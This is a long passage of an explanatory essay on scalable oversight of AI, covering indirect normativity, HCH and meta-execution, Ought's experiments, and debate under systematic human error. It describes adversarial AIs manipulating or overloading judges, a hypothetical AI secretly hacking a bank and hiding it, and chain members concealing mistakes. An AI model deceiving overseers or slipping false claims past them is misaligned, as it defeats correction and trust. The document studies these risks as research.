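Christiano has also worked on a different approach, in which the person whose judgment counts can grow, but only in small steps that they approve of. It is a version of *indirect normativity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a goal by describing a way to work out what is good, without having to write down the result. *Indirect decision theory*, for example, defines the value of a possible world as how good a person would judge it to be after ideal reflection.

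Christiano (2012) tried to make such a definition exact in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. His proposal gives the AI whatever values a simulated human would eventually settle on in a hypothetical environment with enormous resources. People who lack time to work out the philosophy could then leave it to the simulated human, who would have plenty. Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precisely stated goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI could pursue it without restrictions and not obviously cause a disaster.

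Christiano later explained to Dai that an AI might be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, and that a hypothetical human living so differently from real people might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. In the terms used for H, the simulated human would face a severe distributional shift.

A newer version appears in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu. It relies on people who live in the real world under an AI's protection. In its simplest form, it works like this:

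1. The AI considers many possible futures and answers a person's questions about what happens to them in each one over the next day.
2. The person chooses which future version of themselves they would most trust to decide next. If one version has eaten and another has missed a meal, they will probably choose the one who has eaten. They can also choose someone else.
3. The AI predicts whom that version would choose, then whom the next one would choose, and continues for a long time.
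4. The AI picks its present action according to how much it predicts the last person in the chain would like it.

Under this scheme, people today only have to judge whether their near-future selves are safe, healthy and free to think, which they know a lot about. A much later person, who has had time to develop the necessary concepts, judges the star plan and decides about the settlers. Until then, the AI mainly has to keep people safe and their options open. It only needs to predict that they won't want to find themselves powerless, not what they will eventually conclude.

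The 2021 report presents this as an illustration and says it may not even be desirable. It assumes that protecting people is fairly easy, that they are basically reasonable, and that they will accept a future in which AIs mostly wait for them to make up their minds.

People in this chain can learn, unlike the copies in HCH. Christiano has said that if all goes well, HCH can also be thought of as a person thinking for a long time. He added that people tend to presume this person would stay aligned, but that neither HCH nor someone who really lived for 10,000 years would stay aligned automatically.

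### How small steps add up

Small steps should limit drift because people have some experience judging them. Most of us can tell whether a year of study has made a friend more thoughtful, or whether a new group has made her afraid to ask questions. People can also take the steps at their own pace. In 2018, Dai suggested that an AI should ultimately serve people living with others in a safe, familiar simulated environment. Shah objected that the real world would then be unfamiliar to them. Dai answered that they could seek out new experiences once they had found a safe way to do it, and Shah withdrew the objection.

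Approving each step doesn't amount to approving the overall change, though. Suppose each day's successor changes their answer to one moral question in a thousand, chosen at random, and never changes it back. After a year, 69% of the original answers would remain, and after ten years, 2.6% would. Each person would disagree with their immediate successor on only one question in a thousand, but the first person might be delighted or horrified by the last. The first person may not be able to tell which reaction would be right, because the chain exists to handle questions too distant for them to judge.

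*Eliciting latent knowledge* compares the chain to a "bucket brigade", a line of people passing buckets to put out a fire, and accepts that small errors could send the chain off course. It argues that everyone already takes this risk, because the choices people make today affect who they will be tomorrow, and that they could go on changing as cautiously as they do now. If our future selves can't work out what to do, even with better tools and many generations to think, there isn't much hope anyway.

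This reply is fair for ordinary mistakes but less convincing when something clever is choosing the steps, a case the 2021 report treats separately. In its example, a brilliant marketer shows someone a ten-second advertisement, chosen so that five years later the viewer decides to devote their time to making paperclips. The viewer can look back over their thinking and find nothing wrong with it.

The proposed defence is to compare many futures that looked equally good to the person beforehand. If 999 harmless-looking advertisements lead to people who don't care about paperclips, and one leads to someone who loves them, the AI should distrust that one, even if nobody understands how it works.

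An unusual result can be the correct one. The 2021 report describes a hypothetical case in which people can think clearly only in the air they are used to, and very slowly go mad in any slightly different air. If the AI compares thousands of possible atmospheres, most of the resulting people will be mad, so their views will look normal. The report therefore adds a preference for conditions like those to which people are adapted, and suggests making changes slowly when in doubt.

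It's hard to apply this preference to the settlers. Suppose that in most comfortable futures, people reset AI assistants every day and come to think of copied minds as files. In a few, they make friends with a copied mind and come to think of copies as people. If we took the most common view, we would conclude that copied minds are files. We can't settle the matter by looking at human history, because our ancestors did neither of these things.

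The people in the chain may also have a reason to hide a mistake. Suppose someone in a distant future realises that the deletions were mass killing. If they report this, the AI will choose a different action now, and their world will never exist. Christiano raised this problem in the exchange with Dai and said it wasn't clear how to deal with it.

People whose values have drifted might not realise it. In an interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, Christiano said he was scared that humanity's views about what it wants might develop badly as AI does more of the thinking. People whose views had developed badly would be happy with them, and "there's no one looking outside of the system" to tell them to try again. If he learned that people would reach different moral views with AI than without it, he wouldn't know which views were right.

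### Is imitation any worse than our own research?

If ordinary reflection can go wrong in all these ways, it may be unfair to count these failures against H. One researcher told Steiner that his argument about attractors would count equally against people's own research, and thought this was the best case for imitation.

Steiner replied that the copies share one personality and exchange only narrow messages. He added that a node's message is supposed to be an answer, whereas the thoughts a person carries into the next day don't have to be.

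The other researcher didn't think that last point was a real restriction. The top node could ask for the most useful thoughts that H could have in a million sessions. The next node could ask the same question with one fewer session, read the answer and add to it. The tree would then work like one long train of thought. Copies of H would have to learn earlier results by reading about them, and would lose some intuitions they couldn't put into words, but longer sessions would give them time to read.

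The reading could eventually fill a whole session. Suppose each session lasts two weeks and adds 20 pages that every later copy must read, and that H reads 200 pages a day. After 140 sessions, the next copy would need all two weeks to read them. Summaries would help, but the settlers turned into records in the summaries. If each session lasted several years instead, H would have time to read and reflect, but also time to absorb the assistants' views. Longer sessions make the frozen overseer more like a person who learns, with the same risks.

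The same researcher proposed that the AI ask a real person whenever several plausible predictions of their answer disagreed. It would need to ask less and less often. This could keep the imitation accurate in unfamiliar situations, but when the AI asked H about the settlers, it would get H's answer, including any mistake in it.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation against a different worry, that an advanced AI trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction. They answer six arguments for this worry, most of which involve a subroutine somewhere inside the AI. Even if they are right about all six, a perfect imitation of H could still approve the star plan, which would delete twenty million people without causing extinction.

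The comparison with our own research does show that some criticisms of H are unfair. If no human would ever see the settlers as people, then failing to see it is not a fault of amplification. But human researchers argue with people unlike themselves, remember their doubts for decades and usually work slowly enough for others to object. A fast tree could make in an afternoon a mistake that would take a human field thirty years, and the ships could leave that evening, before critics had time to respond.

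How reassuring the argument is also depends on what people would do without the tree. Researchers trying to make AI safe may have little time, and if their own work might fail anyway, a fast imitation that is only slightly less reliable could be well worth using. The star plan has no such deadline unless a rival is about to launch. People could spend another century thinking about the settlers first, and a quick imitation of our research isn't a substitute for that.

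## Does showing the overseer only small pieces help, and what does it cost?

A message can't corrupt an overseer who never reads it, so Christiano's main defence against attacks is to split each question into pieces so small that no copy of H sees enough at once to be in danger. Designers could use this defence with a frozen person, a learner or a panel, but it would limit what any of them could understand.

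### One sentence in pieces

*Meta-execution* answers a question without any node seeing the whole question or line of reasoning. Nodes exchange messages made of text and pointers. A pointer, written here as a letter in square brackets, stands for another message, or for a copy of H that has read something and can answer questions about it. A node can open a pointer, question another copy, or finish by sending back an answer. Each node has a fixed budget for opening pointers and asking questions, and when it asks for help, it must give the helper part of that budget.

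Suppose the system receives the sentence "Dana is not playing solitaire", and a user asks whether Dana is playing patience. Christiano imagined that the phrase "not playing solitaire" might make H fail.

1. The first node sees only "the sentence with the characters [x]". It leaves [x] closed and asks helpers to find the spaces, which they can do one character at a time.
2. Five copies of H each read one word.
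3. Other nodes ask these copies what part each word plays, and build "the claim that [a] has the property [y]". Here [y] leads to "does not have the property [z]", and [z] leads to "is now playing [w]".
4. One copy compares [w] with the game in the user's question and reports that they are the same.
5. A node reads "The user asks whether [a] has the property [z], and the sentence denies it", and answers no.

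No node has read the dangerous phrase, so an attacker would have to lead the nodes to write it themselves. If a node chose at random among 20 equally good ways to express each of the three words, it would write the exact phrase once in 8,000 times on average. Voting could deal with accidents that rare. It's less clear what would protect an H who fails just from thinking of the phrase, since a node that saw "does not" next to a card game might guess the rest.

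Reading everything one word at a time is less slow than it sounds, because nodes can divide the work across rounds. They might split a long message into sentences in one round and the sentences into words in another.

An overpowering argument is harder to split into small pieces. Suppose someone argues that anything a backup can restore is a record, that a backup can restore the settlers, and that the settlers are therefore records. One node sees only "Everything with the property [a] is a [b], and [c] has the property [a], so [c] is a [b]", and confirms that the conclusion follows. Another judges the first premise without the story around it, and may notice that a backup could restore a person too. Christiano hopes this more abstract way of judging arguments would be more accurate than H's direct reaction. He worried less about arguments that survive every inspection than about the simpler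 problem that people may be unable to evaluate real arguments this way and have to read them whole.

He thought experiments could settle much of this. For example, people could play the nodes while an adversary tried to expose them to some simple idea, and researchers could see whether they reached a good decision without encountering it. Trying meta-execution in a programming project made him more optimistic. But he later wrote in a note added to his proposal that, although the basic approach still seemed plausible, "it's now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". He didn't explain why in the note.

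### Why smaller questions might be safer

Christiano's argument for the basic approach needs some measure of how complex a query is.

1. Some queries are too simple to split. Let k₀ be the complexity below which this happens.
2. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one copy of H. The hope is that kᴬ is greater than k₀, so that every query too simple to split is safe.
3. The group splits anything more complex into simpler queries, until every piece is below kᴬ.
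4. No copy then meets an attack, so the simplest attack on the group must be more complex than kᴬ. A group made of such groups should be harder still to attack, and after enough repetitions nobody could find an attack at all.

To define complexity, Christiano imagines asking H to pick a query at random. If µ(Q) is the probability that H picks the query Q, the complexity of Q is k(Q) = −log µ(Q). With logarithms to base 2, a query that H would pick one time in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits. A query is therefore simple if H is likely to pick it, and its complexity measures how much searching it would take to find it.

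Half the time, H picks a query by imagining a larger one and choosing a subquery that comes up in answering it. "When did [a] happen?" could come up when someone asks whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Because many larger queries lead to it, H is more likely to pick it than any one of them.

Suppose each query has 16 subqueries. Starting from a query Q, H has a one in two chance of going on to a subquery and a one in 16 chance of choosing a particular subquery Q′, so the chance of reaching Q′ is one in 32. If M equally likely queries, including Q, lead to Q′, then µ(Q′) is at least M/32 times µ(Q). Q′ is therefore certain to be simpler than Q if M is more than 32, meaning that someone who sees Q′ has more than 32 equally likely guesses about where it came from. Since 32 is 2⁵, this guarantee requires Q′ to discard about 5 bits of information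 about its source.

The star plan shows a possible drawback of using small pieces. The question "How should we bring this batch of records up to standard?" does well on Christiano's test because it might come from a hospital, a library or a settlement. The same ambiguity is why the node that read it didn't object to deleting people. The node could have opened a pointer to find out what the records were, but each pointer it opens restores some of the information that the splitting was supposed to remove.

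The argument depends on several claims that nobody has proved, including that H can always split a complex query into simpler ones, that all the simplest queries are safe, and that a group cooperates whenever its members do. Christiano's own example of two innocent questions about the user's values gives a reason to doubt the last claim. He also expected someone to replace the measure of complexity, writing, "There's no way that this is the right definition to use".

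### Two words at a time

In considering how much a copy of H could safely see, Christiano felt safe about 10⁸ messages and unsafe about 10³⁰. These numbers correspond to about 27 and 100 bits on his measure of complexity.

A *red team*, a group that deliberately tries to make a system fail, could check the first number. By Christiano's estimates, ten people would need between 18 days and five years to do this. Even at the fastest rate, the same team would need about 5 × 10²⁰ years to check 10³⁰.

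In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders treats these numbers as limits on how many different inputs a copy of H may ever receive. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸ possible pairs, so at the safer limit a copy could see any two words but no more. The unsafe limit would allow about seven words.

Testers can go through all of a set this small, which is an advantage over random testing. If each person checked 200,000 pairs a year, 500 people could cover the whole set in a year and leave no untested pair for an attacker to find. They would still have to recognise failures, which could be difficult if a corrupted copy hid its change of mind.

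### Replacing H with a table

Saunders distinguishes this *low-bandwidth* oversight from *high-bandwidth* oversight, in which a person reads as much as they can in between 15 minutes and a day. A low-bandwidth overseer is a *narrow-input overseer*, who can pass other information between copies without looking at it.

| | High-bandwidth overseer | Narrow-input overseer |
|---|---|---|
| What people must work out first | Less, because H can tackle some hard problems during the process | How to split tasks safely, and how to do philosophy in explicit steps |
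| Main attraction | H's common sense about people | Testers can check every input |
| Main danger | One corrupted copy may corrupt others | H can't use knowledge that needs the whole picture |

In the narrow version, designers could ask H for a response to each of the 100 million inputs, store the responses in a table, and use the table in place of H. The tree would then consist of many copies of that table. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that such tables could do a task should also doubt that a human limited to narrow inputs could.

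A lookup table avoids the risks of fatigue and persuasion by rhetoric, and people can correct bad entries. But no entry could contain a considered view about copied minds, because the question can't be expressed in two words. Any such view would have to come from a huge number of lookups, so a tester could approve every entry without learning what the view would be.

Saunders warns that anyone who finds the scheme plausible because they imagine sensible people reading whole questions shouldn't become more confident because Christiano thinks it could work. Christiano's hopes rest mainly on the narrow version, which Saunders describes as people first working out how to reason explicitly and an AI then learning that reasoning. Understanding this made Saunders more nervous about the whole approach. Christiano thought other methods, applied to the model after distillation, might still make the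 high-bandwidth version safe.

### Knowledge that doesn't fit into pieces

People know a lot that they can't put into words. A good translator may have to read a whole sentence before the right translation comes to mind, and can't pass that skill on to helpers who each see only one word. Christiano accepted this loss, and wrote that after enough rounds the system might know no French at all and recommend a dictionary.

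In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai argues that being helpful depends on the same kind of knowledge. To help someone, H forms a picture of that person, works out what they mean, and balances the request against their values while keeping them in control. H can't explain exactly how to do any of this. An H who sees only fragments would be "overly literal" and often wouldn't notice that a sentence had two meanings, because noticing takes a good grasp of the language.

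Dai gave the example of an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks a bank because it doesn't know that the user would think this wrong. Christiano replied that a competent AI should easily avoid this mistake, and that the mistake wouldn't make the AI incorrigible unless the AI hid the hack to stop the user from correcting it. In the same discussion, he said that a system could fail to recognise a morally important decision, even one that harms huge numbers of simulated minds, without being incorrigible.

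By that standard, the tree could delete half a million people per settlement and still be corrigible. The distinction gives Christiano a more realistic target, but the people in charge would have to discover the mistake from the tree's own summaries.

The system might recover the missing skills by learning from books, recordings and outside experts, but Dai saw two problems with this. If the nodes only carry out literal instructions, it's unclear what they add over training a model directly on those sources. Learning from outside experts also brings back the original dilemma, since large questions might corrupt them and small ones wouldn't draw out what they know.

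Christiano agreed that the small core of reasoning he was looking for couldn't reliably detect ambiguity, but he hoped it would get better at understanding users as the tree grew. If amplification worked, he thought it was about equally likely to use a core that people understood explicitly or a messier one learned from humans. He granted that even a good core would leave a question unsolved: "Can we avoid value drift over the process of deliberation?"

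Saunders was more hopeful about preparing H in advance. A copy with 15 minutes might miss an ambiguity, but AI researchers could spend years working out how to train copies and their assistants to find it. Dai thought this would amount to writing a program that understands people and using the copies as "human transistors" to run it, and asked why the program couldn't just run on a computer. Christiano gave two reasons and thought the first was more important. The program might be far too slow to run directly, and amplification could train a fast approximation of it. Copies of H could also do more with a small input than any rule a programmer could write by hand.

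Dai also worried about how such a system would learn values. People start with some inherited sense of what others care about and revise it in ways nobody can fully explain. A system assembled from small pieces would have to improvise both the starting sense and the way of revising it. Christiano accepted that moral progress might then fall behind other kinds of progress. He wanted an AI that could at least discuss this risk sensibly and hand questions back to people when it reached its limits. Dai replied that an AI with an improvised method might not know where those limits were. In the star plan, the nodes would hand back the question about the settlers only if one of them noticed it.

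### Ought's experiments

Dai and Christiano both wanted evidence, and the research group Ought tried to provide some by splitting tasks among people who each saw very little. Ought (2018) described early experiments in which people either split questions into subquestions or took turns editing a shared workspace. At this stage, Ought was trying to learn how to run such experiments, and it didn't present the results as strong evidence about whether splitting works.

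By the following year, Ought had moved from splitting the work itself to splitting the job of checking experts' work. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge has to tell an honest expert from a malicious one. Each judge could read only 650 characters and ask up to six questions. Each question started another game, in which a new judge chose between the two experts' answers. The experts could lie about almost anything except what was in a source text and where it appeared.

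Ought (2020) then published a more detailed experiment with film reviews. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The method rejected the claim if judges thought any step was probably invalid.

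The main analysis covered 49 reviews. At the settings that worked best, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and another reasonable choice lowered the accuracy to 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. Arguments with an extra layer of claims did slightly better than those with quotations alone, but the experiment was too small to show whether the difference was real.

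Many mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The quotations included the words "rich kids" and "brats", which made the characters sound like teenagers. Someone who read the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, partly because one had graduated from college, but no short quotation made this clear. In another case, the evidence showed that a reviewer was glad a banned film had spread abroad. Judges accepted the claim that the reviewer was glad its political message had spread, but the reviewer cared about its artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could answer only with quotations, and no single sentence in the review pointed out what was missing.

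The word "record" misled the nodes in the star plan much as "kids" misled these judges. Longer quotations or written rebuttals might fix some of these errors, and Ought suggested both larger arguments and simpler steps. But the film reviews contained the missing facts, whereas no document settles whether a copied mind is a person.

### What later experiments found

AI models have since made much finer splitting practical. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used them to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Each model call chose a single move, given only the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. For each move, the system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of any other, and threw out answers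 that were too long or badly formatted.

If each answer is right with probability p, and there is only one likely wrong answer, the right answer wins such a vote with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)³). If answers are wrong one time in a thousand and the errors are independent, the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle is about one in a thousand. But Meyerson and colleagues gave the models the strategy in advance, and every move had a right answer. They leave open whether some important problems can't be split this way, or whether finding the right split would take too much computation.

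Splitting a task can also make the results worse. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites an experiment on a planning task whose steps had to happen in order. Every arrangement of several agents did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

Medium-sized pieces may work best. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, divided the same sales-tax problems among different numbers of AI workers. One worker got 72% right and five got 77%, while the two arrangements in between both got 83%. However, 40 test cases were too few to establish that medium-sized pieces were best. When Santos inserted one false but correctly formatted record, accuracy fell in every arrangement. It fell most in those with the smallest pieces, where workers saw little else that could give them reason to doubt the record.

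In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) tested splitting as a defence against attacks. Their method differs from meta-execution because each AI judge sees all the evidence but decides only a few questions about it. On one research project with 116 requirements, splitting the questions this way raised the judges' agreement with human experts from 0.60 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving a single judge as much computation as the whole group didn't help.

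Splitting also protected overloaded judges from manipulation. In one test, an adversary wrote eight descriptions of the same work and chose the most effective. A single judge accepted 30% of the requirements that the work had failed, up from 8%, while the divided judges accepted 4%. Splitting helped much less when the adversary argued persuasively about each requirement. In tests on legal work, such arguments raised wrong acceptances from 33% to 51% for a single judge, and divided judges still accepted 40%. Adding an AI that argued the other side reduced this to 16%.

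When the adversary could rewrite its arguments for five rounds, it eventually got 55% of the failed requirements past the divided judges and 39% past those who also heard an opponent. The opponent also made judges reject 24% to 31% of the requirements that the work had met. Splitting single requirements into smaller checks is closer to what meta-execution does. Akinwande and colleagues found no general benefit from this, and it reduced accuracy in most of their tests.

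None of these experiments asked anyone to make an unfamiliar moral judgment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods assume one person can judge each piece clearly and correctly, although experts may disagree about some pieces. Shi and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that it "remains open" which tasks people can usefully split, and how to preserve the purpose of the oversight when they do. An opponent would help with the star plan if it could tell the judge that the faulty records are people, but it would have to see more of the plan than a narrow-input overseer is allowed to see in order to know that.

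## Can oversight work when the human is wrong in unknown places?

Designers split questions to keep H from making mistakes. They could instead accept that H will make some and build a process that reaches good verdicts even though nobody knows which questions H gets wrong.

Suppose H misjudges 10% of all questions about settlement plans. An adversary who knows which ones, and who chooses the question, can win every time. Now suppose someone draws five different questions at random, each bearing on the same decision, and takes the majority verdict. If H's errors are independent, the majority verdict will be wrong only about 0.9% of the time. H is equally fallible in both cases, but in the second nobody can pick the questions H misjudges, and no single answer decides the outcome.

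In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes moving from the first case towards the second by using debate between two AIs, with a human as the judge.

### A small, unknown share of errors

Irving treats the human as a random function H: X → ΔY, where X is the set of possible questions, Y is the set of possible answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over Y. For example, the human might call the deletion of faulty settlers a repair 53% of the time and a killing 47% of the time.

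A larger procedure, M, consults H many times and combines the answers. M is usually a tree of arguments with H answering at the bottom, much like HCH. Running M in full would take too long, so the debaters follow one path through the tree and H judges only what they find there.

Ideally, M would be safe whatever mistakes H made, but Irving thinks this is a lot to ask. More realistically, designers will have a procedure that is safe if H makes no errors, or only random ones. They then need an assumption about H's systematic errors, and a debate that stays safe if that assumption is true. Irving suggests assuming that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, without assuming which questions those are.

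### A debater who can overrule the human

In Irving's version of debate, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it's false. Bob also chooses a set of questions, covering at most a fraction ε of μ, on which he can replace H's answer with any other. These replacements represent H's unknown errors. If both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument would still hold if H were wrong on any set of questions of that size.

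Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 10%, so Bob can overrule 100 answers. If Alice's case for the star plan depends entirely on H calling the deletions a repair, Bob overrules that answer and wins. If her case depends on the majority of 300 answers and all 300 support her, she still wins 200 to 100 after Bob reverses 100 of them. But if only 240 support her, she loses 140 to 160.

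Bob's set of questions would be too large to write down, so Irving represents it with a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff:

1. The developers give Bob the main question and save a copy of him.
2. They draw random questions from μ and ask Cliff which ones to overrule, to check that the share is small enough.
3. Alice and Bob debate. When they reach a question for H, Cliff decides whether Bob may overrule the answer. The developers reset Cliff to the saved state each time.

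The resets stop Bob from changing the set to suit whichever question turns out to matter. But Cliff has to work out in advance which of H's answers to distrust, and that could be very hard. Irving also isn't sure how well the method would work when debaters have limited computing power, as any real debater would.

### Which questions count?

The assumption about ε depends heavily on the choice of μ, which could be the distribution of questions people normally receive or the distribution trained debaters put to H. Irving warns that these could be extremely different.

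Suppose ε is 1% and questions about copied minds make up 0.1% of the questions people normally receive. H could be wrong about all of them without violating the assumption. If the debaters learned to end every debate with a question about copied minds, H would be wrong every time.

Bob's power to overrule H protects us here, because a set covering 1% of normal questions can include every question about copied minds. Alice could then never win an argument that relied on H's views about copied minds, even if those views were all correct. The process would therefore be safe but wouldn't help with the star plan.

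Dai raised this difficulty in the comments, using an imaginary oracle that can determine whether any computer program will ever stop. The answers relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of all the oracle's answers, so Bob could overrule every relevant one. Alice would then have to prove her claim without the oracle.

The designers could instead measure errors on the questions the debaters actually ask. Bob could then overrule only 1% of those, and Alice could win. But the designers would have to assume that H is right about 99% of questions about copied minds, and nobody has good evidence for that.

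Dai also asked how to check ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving suggested comparing H's answers with those of larger, more expert teams that have more time. This should work well for the water plan, but a team could share H's mistake about copied minds. He also suggested raising ε until the process stops being useful for its task, then lowering it a little, though he admits that this option "isn't amazing". It would show the most caution a project can use and still be useful, which could be much less than H's error rate requires.

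### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

Later work has developed the idea that a verdict shouldn't depend on any single answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

Suppose Alice says that most of 99 research papers support her claim. If she says that 66 do, but there is no majority, then at most 49 support her and at least 17 of the 66 are misdescribed. Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a false statement by checking one of the 66 at random. If Alice instead says that exactly 50 papers support her, a single false statement could decide the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, Alice loses if she relies on an argument like the second one.

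Each statement may rest on further statements, so the debate can continue for several levels. If Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of following a false statement down each level, he has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of reaching a false one at the bottom of d levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that chance is at least 1/64, so 293 repetitions would expose a false claim at least 99% of the time. Checking every statement at the bottom instead would take about 970,000 judgments if every statement rested on 99 others.

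Bob doesn't need to know which statements are false, which makes the method more realistic than one that relies on an all-knowing opponent. But the proof assumes that H's answers at the bottom are correct. If H thinks of the settlers as records, an Alice who says they are people will lose. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for a human who carries out a check wrongly, but its guarantee requires a limit on how often this happens, and that number has to be supplied for each application.

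In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the need for a second AI when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human answers changed. They argue that results based on human judgment should have this property anyway, because people make mistakes. Designers could add this property by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

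*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method that saves and resets an AI's state, much as Irving does with Cliff. The AI had to report the majority verdict of an image classifier that was run up to 67 million times on small parts of a picture. Reversing the verdict typically required changing about 30% of the classifier's answers, so a checker had to inspect only about 80 of them to reduce the chance of accepting a false report to around one in a trillion.

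The experiment shows how little checking it takes to catch an AI that misreports many answers, but not how to catch a judge whose answers are wrong. Guan and colleagues chose pictures with fairly clear majorities and showed the classifier random parts of them, whereas a hostile debater would choose the most misleading parts. They also point out that the checker could have sampled the answers to such a simple vote without the AI's help.

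Li and colleagues prove that their method uses close to the fewest human judgments possible for each individual claim, not just for the hardest ones. This limit applies to methods that can only ask the human questions and know nothing about how the human reaches the answers, so learning more about how people go wrong might be one way around it.

### Correcting for known biases

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on Irving's proposal, wanted a much richer theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or out of their depth, and many of these mistakes are roughly random. Manipulation causes mistakes in a particular direction. An overseer's designers could take these differences into account.

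Shah and colleagues suggest either avoiding situations that cause extreme bias or correcting the bias by "inverting" a model of human behaviour. Inverting the model means working backwards from what a person said to what they would have said without the bias. For example, suppose raters add one point for every 100 words in a report, regardless of its content. They give 7 points to a 500-word report and 6 to a 200-word one. Subtracting the points for length leaves 2 and 4, so the shorter report is better.

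The correction could also go wrong, because longer reports often contain more useful information. Researchers can test this by checking whether the extra words helped readers answer questions. Such a test is harder to find for values. If H consistently gives a copied person half the weight of an original one, H may be biased against copies, or may really value them half as much. Both explanations fit every answer H has given, but only the first calls for a correction. Shah and colleagues call it ambitious to learn a model of human biases, and warn that new biases may matter as the tasks get harder.

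*Can we trust the judge* proposes using signal detection theory, which separates a judge's ability to tell good from bad from the judge's readiness to say yes. Suppose H approves 90% of good plans and 60% of bad ones. If half of all plans are good, H's approval raises the chance that a plan is good from 50% to only 60%. Developers can calculate this figure only if they have already tested H on plans they know to be good or bad.

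Dearnaley proposes that AIs study human values and the mistakes people make in expressing them, then use the results to build better-aligned successors. The first AIs would need values close enough to human ones to motivate them to do this well, and people would need to know how close is enough. Dearnaley also points out that the process might have several stable end points. In that case, an AI could correct every bias it found and still settle on values that people would have rejected if they had seen the alternatives.

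*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out what developers would have to show before relying on debate. According to the sketch, random human errors should cancel out during training, but systematic ones would remain. Researchers could measure systematic errors in subjects like mathematics, though the results might not carry over to others. They also don't know how low systematic error must be for the safety case to hold, and people may have biases that nobody has discovered. The sketch suggests letting debaters block the kinds of claims that people tend to misjudge.

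Its main argument applies only where a few mistakes couldn't cause a disaster. An AI doing ordinary research might meet that condition, since people can discard a bad result. The star plan wouldn't, because one wrong approval could lead to the deletion of twenty million people.

### Rules, refusals and inspectors

Other safeguards don't require an estimate of H's error rate. Udell, who described the questions that might turn H against the task, suggests having H follow a rulebook throughout training, in the hope that the model will learn to do the same. The rules could forbid open-ended computer searches and require H to reply "unable to safely answer this question" when asked about politics or about decision theory, the study of how to make choices, including how to respond to threats. The designers wouldn't need to foresee each dangerous message, because they could exclude whole subjects.

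A rule helps only if H recognises the cases that it covers. H could miss that "Decline any question about whether something is a person" applies to the star plan, because the node that recommended the deletions was reading about records. "Before you recommend deleting anything, find out what it is" might work better. If one node in 10,000 recommends a deletion, a tree of 1.1 million nodes would have to investigate only about 110 cases. But someone has to think of the rule in advance, and a node that opens one of the records still has to recognise a person in it.

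Udell would also add nodes to inspect other nodes' work and remove any node that had turned against the task. This would roughly double the resources needed. Saunders suggested to Udell that AIs could debate whether a question was too manipulative before any node had to read it.

Inspectors could catch a node that starts lying, especially if they read its work without reading the message that converted it. They would be less useful against an honest mistake unless they had different backgrounds from H, because copies of H would make the same mistake.

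Udell accepts that these safeguards would slow the tree and leave some questions unanswered, and that less careful projects might overtake it. Udell still considers the problem of adversarial questions tractable, because the tree can always decline to answer when it isn't sure.

### Questions that can't wait

Declining can have serious drawbacks. Dai asked whether people would have to give up AI's help with moral and social progress, which seems impossible to separate from politics. If the tree helps with engines and copying machines but not with ethics, people might be able to launch the star plan's ships long before they know whether they should.

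Udell thought so, at least at first. Udell believed people reason so badly about politics that the early system should stick to subjects people reason about well and help build a better system, which could tackle politics later. This order is sensible if people can wait until then for help with politics.

Dai's other objection was that rivals or potential partners might force such questions on people anyway. Suppose a rival threatens to launch its own ships unless it receives half of the settlements. People would have to respond, and a tree that declined to discuss threats would leave them to respond without its help. Udell found this more worrying, since people might need a lot of decision theory just to finish making AI safe. Udell hoped they could avoid the most dangerous parts of decision theory, but called this answer inadequate.

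In a related exchange with Dai, Irving compared imperfect philosophical theories to Newton's physics, which is wrong but works across a wide range of cases. Dai objected that we can't say exactly where our philosophical theories are right, and that building an imperfect one into AI could be disastrous, especially if there are adversaries. Irving answered that people began to see the limits of Newton's physics long before they had relativity or quantum theory to replace it. Debaters could similarly point out that a question lies outside the range where people have tested a philosophical theory, even if no one has a better theory yet. Irving accepted that the approach would fail if people needed the better theory to compete.

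We can state at least one such limit for copied minds. "Everyone counts equally" is a principle that people have tested only in a world where each person has one body and one life. A tree that declined to apply the principle outside those conditions would stop before approving the star plan, provided it noticed that the conditions no longer held.

### When the errors aren't rare

As with voting among copies, asking many questions helps only if H is usually right. The table shows how often the majority would be wrong if H's errors were independent.

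| Share of questions H misjudges | Majority of 5 wrong | Majority of 101 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | Almost never |
| 40% | 32% | 2% |
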